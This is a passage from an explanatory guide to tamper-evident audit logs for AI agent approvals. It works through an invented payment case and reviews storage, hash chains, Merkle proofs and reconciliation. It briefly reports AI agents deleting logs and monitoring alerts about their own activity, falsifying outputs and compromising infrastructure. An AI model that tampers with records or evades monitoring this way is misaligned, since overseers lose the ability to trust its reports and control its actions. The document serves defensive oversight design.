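The falsified outputs the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they warn that they could have missed subtler ones. Storage permissions would not have prevented the falsification, because the entries were already false when they reached the log. Detecting false entries requires a record from another source, such as the system that received the command.

In the same investigation, some agents edited or deleted logs inside their containers, the isolated environments where they worked, but the transcripts came from a source stored separately. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the investigators did not see any agent successfully edit that source between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that one succeeded later, because OpenAI reported that agents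 went on to compromise more of its infrastructure.

Moth's blog post *OpenAI's New AI Deleted the Evidence of Its Own Hacking* describes an earlier case from OpenAI's February 2026 system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) During a security test, the model reportedly gained access to a monitoring system and deleted alerts about its own activity. The post is a second-hand account, so the system card is the better source for details. If the account is right, moving a log to another system isn't enough to protect it when the agent can find a credential for that system.

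The people who need a record may also never have had all of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company analysed "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. But the company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says staff retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside server that the agents had taken over. Staff matched these against Hugging Face's own platform logs and recovered about 17,600 actions. "Full" may have meant all of the log that Hugging Face had found, rather than everything the agents did.

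*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. Otherwise, an affected company has only its own logs and whatever else it can find.

### Who should write the entries

The approval gate and the payment gateway should write the most important entries, using credentials that the model never sees. An agent that writes its own approval entries could record an approval that nobody gave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the agent that plans a task is not an inherently trusted decision-maker. A separate component should therefore check each tool call when the agent makes it. Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that a policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, should make and record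 the authorisation decision.

Even if a credential is kept out of the prompt, an agent with a shell may be able to read it from configuration files or the settings of running programs. The gate should therefore run under a different operating-system account, and preferably on a different machine.

The harness still records the "resumed" and "executed" events, so each writer should have its own credential, and the store should accept only certain event types from each. An agent that takes over the harness could then submit a false "executed" event but could not forge an "approved" one.

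Some logging tools run inside the agent. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that a developer can add to an agent with one line of code. The package records tool calls, data access and approvals in a file, and links the entries so that later edits are detectable. But an agent that can run code on the same machine may be able to stop the recorder or delete the file, so each entry should be sent to a store on another machine as soon as it is written.

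### Storage options

The simplest store is a table in the database that the agent's application already uses. It costs almost nothing, and unlike the more elaborate options, it lets the gate save the "approved" event and the request's new status in a single transaction. Either both changes take effect or neither does, so the two stay consistent after a crash. However, the agent can alter the table if its credential allows it, and so can any developer with access to the database.

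Revoking permissions to change or delete entries in the table fixes much of this. In SQL, the language of most such databases, UPDATE changes rows, DELETE removes them and TRUNCATE empties a whole table. Fruxon's *Approval Auditing*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, says the company has revoked all three on its audit table for its application's database role. A bug in the application, or someone with a stolen application credential, therefore can't rewrite past entries.

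In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the commands for the invented case would be:

```sql
REVOKE ALL ON approval_events FROM gate_writer;
GRANT INSERT ON approval_events TO gate_writer;
```

The role `gate_writer` can now add events and do nothing else. It must not own the table, because an owner can restore its own permissions or drop the table. A common mistake is to let the application run its own database upgrades, which usually requires a role that owns the tables. Database administrators still have full control. The role can still insert false events, which is another reason to keep its credential away from the agent.

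Keeping the log in a separate service or cloud account prevents the application's administrators from changing entries. Anything that writes to the log gets a credential that can only append, and different staff administer the log. The company then has another service to run, monitor and pay for, and another set of credentials to replace when they expire. Approvals may also have to stop when the log service is down.

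Object storage, which cloud providers sell for keeping files in bulk, can put a retention lock on a file that blocks deletion or overwriting until a set date. Amazon's version has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the file early or shorten the lock. In compliance mode nobody can, including the account's main administrator, although closing the cloud account still destroys the files.

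Compliance mode is the stronger protection, but it also keeps mistakes from being removed until the lock expires. A password accidentally recorded in an entry with a seven-year lock stays there for seven years.

Amazon's lock protects each stored version of a file, but someone with write access can still add a newer version under the same name, or a marker that hides the file from ordinary listings. Either can mislead a reader. The original is still there, but an auditor will find it only by listing all versions.

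Finally, another organisation, such as a customer, an audit firm or a specialist provider, can hold the log. Nobody at the company can then change an entry alone. This option takes the most work because it needs a contract and a review of what data the company may share. There is usually also a fee. In a cheaper version, the company gives the outsider only the number of entries and the log head, a short value that commits to all of them. The outsider can then help to detect a missing entry but can't restore it. As Help Net Security points out, a vendor that runs this check itself gives its customers no assurance.

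Storage space costs little in every case, and far less than staff time. The six events for apr-204 take up about 4 kilobytes, so a company with 1,000 such requests a day would produce about 1.5 gigabytes a year.

| Storage | Who can still change or delete an entry | Cost and operating burden |
|---|---|---|
| Table in the agent's database | The agent, if its credential covers the table; developers; database administrators | Almost none |
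| Table with UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE revoked | The table's owner and database administrators | Short setup, and a check of permissions after each database upgrade |
| Separate service or account with an append-only credential | Administrators of that service or account | Another service to run and monitor, with its own credentials |
| Object storage, governance mode | Anyone with the permission to bypass the lock | Low storage fees; someone must control the bypass permission |
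| Object storage, compliance mode | Nobody until the lock ends, short of closing the account | Low storage fees; mistakes stay until the lock ends |
| Log at another organisation | That organisation's administrators | Contract, fees and a data-sharing review |

Many agents don't need the later rows, and a simple log that works reliably is better than a locked archive that nobody checks. Infosecurity Magazine notes that an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the same controls as one that can move money or change records. For an agent that drafts replies for staff to edit, a table with revoked permissions is enough. Even an ordinary table is defensible if the agent has no shell or database credential and its actions are easy to undo.

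AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", is in the same NIST catalogue of controls as AU-3. It requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. Enhancements for more sensitive systems include write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, and two-person approval for deletions.

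An agent that can't change stored entries may still be able to edit the harness's configuration and turn logging off. None of the storage options prevents this, so the configuration needs the same protection as the log.

### Writing the entry before the action runs

The software should log the approval before it makes the payment. If it pays first, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no recorded approval. Each log entry must also survive a power failure. Operating systems normally hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk, so the store should force the write with a command called fsync and confirm the entry only after the write finishes.

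For apr-204 the sequence would be:

1. Dana Reyes clicks "approve", and the gate sends the "approved" event to the store.
2. The store writes the event to disk and confirms it.
3. The gate accepts the approval and lets the harness resume the run.
4. The harness sends the "executed" event and waits for confirmation before it sends the payment.
5. The gateway reports the outcome to the store.

The invented record follows this order. The store has the "executed" event at 09:05:11.090, and the gateway accepts the payment at 09:05:12. Despite its name, the event shows only that the harness was about to send the payment, which is another reason to check with the gateway when no outcome follows.

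The builder also has to decide what happens when the store is down. A system that fails closed stops until it can record the decision, while one that fails open continues without the record. Fruxon fails closed for human decisions. If it can't save an approval or rejection, the request stays pending and the run doesn't resume. It records the creation and expiry of requests only on a "best-effort" basis, so that a logging fault never blocks a run at those points.

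Fruxon's choice keeps the service available, but the ledger could end up containing a valid approval with no record of what the person approved. This could happen if the "requested" entry, which contains the snapshot of the arguments, fails to save and the store then recovers. The gate should either save the request before showing it to anyone or copy the arguments into the approval entry.

Payments should fail closed. If the store had been down at 09:05 on Monday, Dana Reyes would have seen an error and could have tried again at any time before 17:42. If the outage had lasted until then, the request would have lapsed, the agent would have had to file a new one, and the supplier would have waited another day.

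Failing open makes sense when a delay does more harm than a gap in the log, as with an agent that blocks stolen payment cards. The gate can then keep the entry in a temporary file and send it when the store recovers. The difference between the two timestamps shows that the entry arrived late. The file should be on the gate's machine, where the agent cannot access it, and the gate should alert someone whenever it uses the file.

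### Measurements from a working ledger

Few designs of this kind come with measurements, but Jing (2026) built and tested one in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. It divides the work among four roles: a planner drafts actions, a policy gate allows them, refuses them or refers them to a person, an executor runs the permitted ones, and an auditor reviews the ledger, a text file with one entry per line. Jing assumes that the agent is the adversary or that an attacker controls it, and places the gate, the policy file and the ledger where the agent has no permission to write.

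When the tests ran one action at a time, the ledger was complete. With several programs writing at once, it silently lost entries:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines, fragments of entries that had run into each other. Jing fixed this by having each program lock the file, write its entry in one operation and call fsync. No entries were then lost with one, two, four or eight writers, in five repetitions each, but a write took about 4.5 times as long.

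The loss rates apply to simultaneous writes to one file, and the writers for apr-204 mostly act seconds apart. But a busy company would have many requests in progress at once, and a third of the entries were lost without any tampering. Jing also found that the software skipped malformed lines when it read the ledger, so a reader would not have known that anything was missing. The remedy was a separate check that counts those lines. An ordinary database handles simultaneous writes by itself, which is a good reason not to build an audit trail on a plain file.

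Reading became slower as the ledger grew, because the gate searched the file line by line. Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry:

| Lookup in a ledger of 50,000 lines | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newest entry | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| Oldest entry | 676 ms | 228 ms |

Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 entries within a month or two. In a 24-hour run, every 10,000 lines added 50 milliseconds to the response time. After the change, this increase fell to 25.1 milliseconds. The test program had itself been reading the whole ledger unnecessarily, and in a shorter run with that corrected, the increase fell to 4.6 milliseconds.

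These delays could matter to a gate that handles thousands of automatic decisions an hour, or if an attacker deliberately triggered slow lookups, but not to someone who waited a weekend for an approval. An index on the request identifier avoids most of the searching.

Jing's attack results show how much the operating system's permissions matter. Of 117 disguised dangerous commands, 98.3% succeeded with no controls and 30.8% with the policy gate and its related checks. Adding the sandbox reduced this to 7.7% in a model of the sandbox's behaviour. In a test of 66 commands on the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded.

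The real test also showed that the sandbox blocked writes outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but blocked deletions only on the drive that contained the workspace. One command deleted a decoy file on another drive without an error message. The agent could have deleted an audit log on that drive even though it couldn't edit it, so a builder should test both.

Designs that should fail closed don't always do so. Jing ran 32 tests with deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or a ledger the system couldn't write to, and measured a fail-closed rate of 87.5%. All the results come from one machine with one operating system, and the longest run lasted a day. The tests are most useful as a list of faults to look for in other systems.

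### Where apr-204 should go

For a payment of 48,200 dollars, the separate account with a retention lock is worth the effort. In this invented example, the company opens a second cloud account for the log. Two members of its security team, neither of whom works on the payment system, administer the account. A small log service there accepts new events but has no function for editing or deleting them. It saves each event as a locked file before confirming receipt.

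The service accepts each type of event only from the component responsible for it, so the harness can't submit an approval. The payment gateway reports outcomes directly to the service, so the harness can't alter them on the way.

The company uses governance mode for the first few months, while it checks whether any field contains data it shouldn't keep. It then switches to compliance mode for new entries. Because another firm owns the gateway, the gateway's list of payments gives the company some of the benefit of an outside log at no extra cost.

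The table shows what invoice-agent could do if it had a shell and found the harness's credential. It also shows some changes that people might attempt.

| Attempted change | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the harness's local log | Succeeds, but the local log is only a working copy |
| The agent changes the amount in the "requested" event | Fails, because the log service has no edit function |
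| The agent submits a forged "approved" event | Fails, because the service accepts approvals only from the gate |
| The agent submits a false "executed" event | Succeeds, but no outcome arrives from the gateway |
| A payment-system administrator empties the console's status table | Succeeds, but the company can rebuild the table from the events |
| Dana Reyes rewrites her reason in December | Fails; she can only add a new comment with its own date |
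| A log administrator deletes a stored event | Fails in compliance mode; requires the bypass permission in governance mode |
| A log administrator alters the service so that it discards new events | Succeeds |

Permissions in this arrangement can't block the last change, because someone has to be able to update the log service. The company can require a second person to approve each update, as the AU-9 enhancement does for deletions. If both administrators cooperate to make the change, the gateway's list would still include the payment for apr-204, with no matching approval in the company's log.

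## Detecting altered and missing entries

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect an altered entry even when storage permissions fail to prevent the change, such as when two log administrators collude. These logs usually start with a hash chain, in which the hash stored with each entry depends on all the entries before it.

### Building a hash chain

The log service computes each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

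h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value h_0, usually a string of zeros. Entries need to be serialized in one fixed format, as arguments do for an argument digest.

The example below uses four of the six events for apr-204. The hash values are invented and shortened to four characters.

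1. The service joins h_0 to the "requested" entry and hashes the result, which gives 5c1e.
2. It joins 5c1e to the "approved" entry and gets a907.
3. It joins a907 to the "executed" entry and gets 2bd4.
4. It joins 2bd4 to the "outcome" entry and gets e63f, which is now the log head.

Suppose someone changes the approver in the second entry from dana.reyes to another name in December but leaves the stored hashes unchanged. In March, an investigator recomputes the chain from the start, using each hash to compute the next.

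| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested | 5c1e | 5c1e | Yes |
| 2. Approved (approver changed) | a907 | 91b8 | No |
| 3. Executed | 2bd4 | d02a | No |
| 4. Outcome | e63f | 47c6 | No |

Entries 3 and 4 are unchanged, but their hashes no longer match because each calculation starts from the wrong previous hash. A program that read each previous hash from the log, instead of using the one it had just calculated, would report a mismatch only at entry 2, which helps locate the edit. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

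A hash chain can reveal changes only to the fields included in the hash. In *Hearsay*, a study of who can check an agent's log, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chained ledger whose hashes cover each row's writer, sequence number, type, reference and content, but not its timestamp. They note that only someone with permission to update rows could exploit this, and that adding the timestamp is a trivial change. An approval log needs that change, because otherwise someone with that permission could backdate a late approval to before the deadline without breaking the chain.

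### What a chain alone misses

SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute its hashes. The person who changed the approver's name could replace the last three stored hashes with 91b8, d02a and 47c6, and the investigator would find an unbroken chain. An ordinary laptop can recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes the "executed" and "outcome" entries, the remaining two still form a valid chain with a907 as its head. Anyone reading the log would then think that Dana Reyes approved the payment but nobody sent it.

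*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain in which each event stores the hash of the previous one, by attacking a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed them at the last event because no later event had stored that event's hash. The chain exposed every reordering but no forks, in which a dishonest operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different readers. Each version is a valid chain, so a reader who has only one of them sees nothing wrong.

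### Signatures and outside witnesses

The log service signs each log head with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who rebuilds the chain by recomputing its hashes also needs the private key to sign the new head.

If the signing key is stored on the log server, an intruder who controls the server can sign anything. The key is safer in a separate signing service or a hardware module that other staff administer, so that the log's administrators cannot copy it. They might still submit a rebuilt head for signing, so the service should record the last head it signed and reject any new one that doesn't extend it.

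Signatures don't reveal whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. The signature on the head that the service signed just after Dana Reyes's approval remains valid, so someone who deletes the later entries can present that head as the newest. To detect this, a reader needs to know from someone else that a later head existed.

The log service regularly sends the log head, the number of entries and the time to an outside witness, such as the company's audit firm or a public timestamping service. The witness keeps each of these records. If the company later produces a log with fewer entries than the witness recorded, or one whose hashes don't lead to the recorded head, the witness can detect the discrepancy.

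The interval between deposits limits the protection. If the invented company deposits a head at 18:00 UTC each day, someone has almost nine hours after the Monday approval to rewrite the entries for apr-204 before any witness has a head that covers them. Depositing an extra head after every high-value approval would eliminate most of that delay for very little money.

These measures do not verify that new entries are true. An intruder who controls the log server can add false entries, and the service will chain, sign and deposit them like any others. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to entries written before the intruder took over.

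### Merkle trees and short proofs

With a plain chain, an audit firm that holds only log heads cannot tell whether Tuesday's head extends Monday's without every entry added in between. Similarly, to prove that the log contains the approval for its payment, the supplier would need every later entry, including the company's payments to other suppliers.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses both problems with a version of the Merkle tree. A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left to serve as the log head. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a plain chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that it contains a particular event, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

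Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, so that a site's owner can notice a certificate issued without permission. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification from the IETF, define the hashes as follows:

leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

parent = H(0x01 || left child || right child)

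The different first bytes prevent someone from passing off the contents of a parent as an entry. The four entries for apr-204 give this tree:

```text
              root
            /      \
           g        h
         /   \    /   \
        a     b  c     d
        |     |  |     |
requested     |  |     outcome
       approved  executed
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the "approved" entry is there, the company gives the supplier that entry and two hashes, a and h. The supplier then does the following:

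1. Hash the entry to get b.
2. Hash a and b together to get g.
3. Hash g and h together to get the root.
4. Compare the result with the log head that the audit firm holds.

The supplier never sees the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries needs at most 20 hashes, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 19.9. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that is at most 640 bytes.

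A consistency proof shows that a later log contains every entry in an earlier one, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The proof is a single hash, l, the combined hash of the three new entries. The audit firm hashes the old root, which it already has, together with l and checks that the result matches the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries, the company could not produce a value that passes this check without breaking the hash function.

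The proof is longer when the earlier log doesn't fill a complete subtree. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof has four hashes. Two rebuild the old root, and the other two extend it to the new one. The proof needs at most one more hash than the maximum for an inclusion proof, or 21 hashes for a million entries. A signing service could require such a proof before it signs a new head.

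Proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach treat the log's operator as completely untrusted and assume that at least one honest auditor keeps challenging it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry can alter it with no risk of detection. Readers also need to compare the log heads they receive, because an operator who forks the log can give each reader valid proofs for a different version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and leave the remedy outside their specification. In the invented case, the supplier should get the log head from the audit firm rather than the company.

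### When a plain chain is enough

Confidentiality is a better reason to build a Merkle tree than efficiency, because a tree lets outsiders verify one entry without seeing the rest. A company with 1,000 requests like apr-204 a day writes about 6,000 events daily, and an auditor can rehash a year's worth in minutes without a tree. Adding events to a tree is also fast enough at this volume, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including signatures.

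Bindschaedler and colleagues reach a similar view. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log, a public append-only log like those used for certificates. The researchers see a use for a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, when organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. They compared the designs only on paper and didn't build or measure the alternatives.

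The system groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, links the roots in a chain, and publishes each linked root on a blockchain, a step called anchoring. The events stay private. In the developers' own test with anchoring switched on, the system exposed forks at all ten positions, because the forked version's roots didn't match the published ones.

The cost depends mainly on which network the company uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network, measured the computation each used, and projected the fees at assumed prices. A second-layer network bundles many transactions before settling them on the main network, which makes each transaction much cheaper.

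| Events per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor, at one event per second | Cost of 100,000 events on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a second-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At those prices, a company that records 6,000 events a day and anchors them in batches of 100 would pay about $50 a year on the second-layer network and about $151,000 on the main one. Anchoring once a day would cost less than a dollar a year on the second-layer network and about $2,500 on the main one.

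The delay is negligible for approvals. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with every protection switched on. Plain logging took 20, so the protections added about 27 microseconds, not the full 48 that the researchers describe as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to prepare and sign the anchor.

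Like any log head, a blockchain anchor can't restore lost entries. For apr-204, depositing log heads with the audit firm gives nearly the same protection and is easier to explain to a supplier or a judge. The blockchain would be worth using only if the supplier refused to trust the firm.

### Integrity is different from completeness

All of these methods can show whether entries have changed since the service recorded them (integrity), but not whether every event has an entry (completeness). A chain links only the entries it receives, so it can't reveal an event that was never written. Sequence numbers can reveal that an entry was removed, but an event that never reached the log never received a number, so it leaves no gap.

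If invoice-agent called the payment gateway directly, the log would have no entry for that payment, but the chain, signatures and deposited heads would still pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

A valid chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and making its harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it was computed over the false record.

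The same study audited sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three keep one that the framework itself writes, and one of these logs has its own checksum.

Language models reached these verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's source code three times and had to cite a file and line for its answers, and the majority answer was used. A DeepSeek model repeated the process and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human reviewers checked only the remaining one, and they agreed with Claude. A framework might also have a feature in a separate product that the audit didn't cover. The general finding is plausible, but anyone choosing a framework should check its current version.

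Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that the harness didn't accept, and the researchers could not explain the other 2. In an approval log, the same fault would hide a rejected first attempt at a payment.

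### Careful reading doesn't replace a second record

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot an altered record without seeing the original beside it. They made a single change to copies of 115 records, removing, rewriting or adding one item, and then asked three language models and a panel of twenty people whether each record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
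|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it tended to flag everything as altered. The researchers had refined the changes until another model could not reliably tell which of two copies was altered, so cruder changes would presumably be easier to notice. The human participants were volunteers, not professional investigators.

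Missing material was especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged the invented paragraph all 14 times, probably because the paragraph described a test run for which the record contained no output.

The models were good, however, at identifying the software fault that the agent was fixing. Given the harness's record, they named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. An investigator could therefore get a convincing and correct account of what went wrong from a log and still miss that someone had altered the log.

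### What a second writer caught

For each run, Dai and colleagues then used a program outside the harness to record every message between the harness and the model, along with the processes that started and the files that changed. The harness could not edit this ledger. Software compared the ledger with the harness's own record, classifying anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

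| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three record formats, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Five formats, held-out records | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| Two more formats added to the first test | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions in the second row cover text that a harness writes but never exchanges with the model, such as its own status messages. Without them, the comparison would raise constant false alarms. Using only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the software flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of the 37 contained a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The researchers then extended an existing exemption to cover this output in more formats and added another for aider, and the number flagged fell to one. But they had read some of these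 records by then, so the lower figure is too favourable to rely on.

The first row is better evidence because the researchers committed every rule before the runs. Its zero refers to the search for inventions and rewrites. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the clean records, and all 15 were missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In the third row, the scoring script chosen in advance could not read one database format properly and found only three of the eight omissions in that format. The total of 52 includes all eight, which the researchers counted after decoding the file.

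In another test, a model given the rules and access to the ledger added one invented item to each of 100 records and tried to get it past the comparison. The comparison caught all 65 items with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because the software checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry support only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

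Anyone who compares payments needs the stricter rule. Otherwise one genuine approval could account for two payments of 48,200 dollars to the same supplier.

It also matters where the second writer records events. In another test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger of messages contained the same false result. The record of processes showed the failure because it had captured the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. This record exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs. A company should likewise take its second record from the system where the action has its effect, rather than from a copy of the messages that the harness sends to the model.

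Whoever runs the second writer could still falsify the ledger. As a check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two formats they added later, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls.

The study covers five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks, with runs of at most seven minutes. It doesn't cover payments, emails or approvals that take days. Payments have amounts and reference numbers, which are easier to match than free text, but they also present difficulties the study didn't test, such as refunds and payments that arrive late.

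### Reconciling approvals with payments

Reconciliation is the same comparison in both directions, and accountants have long done it with bank statements. For invoice-agent, someone outside the payments team could run it each morning:

1. Download the previous day's complete list of payments from the gateway, using a read-only login that the agent and the harness don't have.
2. Match each payment to an "executed" event by its idempotency key, and to an "approved" event by the request identifier. Use each event only once.
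3. Compare the amount, currency and account in each match.
4. List the payments that have no matching events.
5. List the "executed" events that have no matching payment.
6. Record the result, including the number of items on each side, as a new entry in the log.

Only step 4 tests whether the log is complete. A program that starts from the company's log and looks up each payment at the gateway can confirm every entry and still miss a payment that was never logged.

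The results for Monday 9 November might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Idempotency key | Company's log | Gateway's list | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| apr-204-payment | 48,200 dollars, approved | 48,200 dollars, accepted | Match |
| apr-207-payment | 3,150 dollars, approved and executed | Nothing | The payment failed to arrive, or the "executed" entry is false |
| apr-209-payment | 6,400 dollars, approved | 64,000 dollars, accepted | Someone or something changed the amount after approval |
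| None | Nothing | 12,900 dollars, accepted | A payment without a recorded approval |

A discrepancy is a reason to investigate, not proof of wrongdoing. The 12,900 dollars may be a payment an employee made by hand, and apr-207 may have reached the gateway just after midnight. The company should write down exceptions for legitimate cases like these before it looks at the results, and define them by something the agent cannot set, such as the login that made the payment. If staff add an exception whenever an item is awkward to explain, the list of discrepancies will soon be empty whether or not the log is complete.

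### Second writers for other actions

The same method works for other kinds of action if an independent system keeps its own record and both records share an identifier. The following suggestions are inferred from how such systems usually work, and Dai and colleagues did not test them.

| Action | Possible second writer | What to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payment gateway or bank | Idempotency key, amount and account | Payments through another provider |
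| Email | Outgoing mail server | Message identifier, recipients and a digest of the content | Messages sent through another mail service |
| Code change | The service that hosts the code repository | Commit hash and the account that uploaded it | Software installed without going through the repository |
| Database change | The database server's audit log | Transaction number and the request identifier | Reads, if the server logs only changes |

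Mail servers often keep the addresses and delivery time but not the message. The company can then show that the agent emailed the approved recipient, but not that it sent the approved text. A mail server that also stores a digest of each message would fix this.

Code changes are the easiest to match to an approval. Git, the most common system for tracking code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash that covers its content and its predecessor, so an approval that names the hash refers to one exact version. The author's name inside a commit is much weaker evidence because whoever creates the commit can type any name. The hosting service's record of which account uploaded the commit is more reliable.

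Databases need more preparation because the server may record that the agent's account deleted 400 rows but not which request allowed it. The harness can attach the request identifier to each transaction, for instance in a comment in the command. The agent may be able to copy an identifier from an earlier request, so the comparison must also cover the table, the rows and the time. An agent with administrator rights on the database could switch off the audit log, leaving no independent record to compare against.

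In each case the second writer records the action but usually not the decision. The payment gateway's records can't show whether Dana Reyes approved apr-204 or someone forged the entry. The company's login service can help if it is separate from the approval system, because it keeps its own record of who signed in, when and with what method. If that record has no sign-in by Dana Reyes that could have opened session c-902, the approval is as suspect as a payment without an approval.

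## Linking a request in one session to a decision in another

Even a complete, unaltered log can be of little use if nothing in it connects Friday's proposal with Monday's decision. That connection is easy to lose because several programs wrote the entries for apr-204 in three sessions spread over a weekend.

### What a long wait does to the trail

When a person responds within seconds, as when a developer approves a command in a terminal, one program can hold the request, the decision and the action in memory. It can then log all three under its own session identifier, so nobody has to link separate records later.

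This stops working over 63 hours. The harness shuts down to free the server, or an operator restarts it for an update, and the process loses any unsaved data. The model's context, the text it receives with each call, may also change, because harnesses often replace older messages with a summary to save space. The summary might include "a supplier payment is awaiting approval" but omit apr-204. The approver works in another application with its own login and database. On Monday a new process continues the work, perhaps on a different server.

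The request identifier has to exist outside the model's text. The approval gate should create it when it receives the tool call, then put it in the log, the saved run state and the notification to the approver. The agent shouldn't choose the identifier, because it could pick that of a request somebody has already approved.

### The identifiers and how long each lasts

Agent software uses many identifiers, and most of them expire before a slow approver answers. The values in the last column are invented.

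| Identifier | What it names | Usual lifetime | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One approval request | Until the company deletes the record | apr-204 |
| Session | One continuous period of work by an agent or a person | Minutes or hours | s-311, c-902, s-340 |
| Run | One execution of the agent | Until it finishes; in some frameworks it also survives a pause | run-58 |
| Thread | A series of runs that share saved state | Until someone deletes the state | th-12 |
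| Tool call | One call that the model proposed | Until the tool replies | call-7 |
| Trace | A chain of operations, recorded for debugging | Usually one incoming request | tr-a1 on Friday, tr-b6 on Monday |
| Task | A piece of work that one agent does for another | Until the receiving agent finishes | None, since invoice-agent works alone |

Products define "session" differently. Agno, a framework for building agents, uses the original session identifier when it continues a paused run, so an Agno session lasts through the whole wait. In Agno, s-311 and s-340 would share one session identifier, which could not show a reader that a different process sent the payment. The harness should generate a new identifier each time it starts and log the framework's identifier in a separate field.

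### Why the request identifier makes the join

A session may contain many requests. Suppose Dana Reyes also approved apr-207 and apr-209 in console session c-902 that Monday. A search for c-902 would return three approvals, and nothing about the session would show which one allowed the $48,200 payment.

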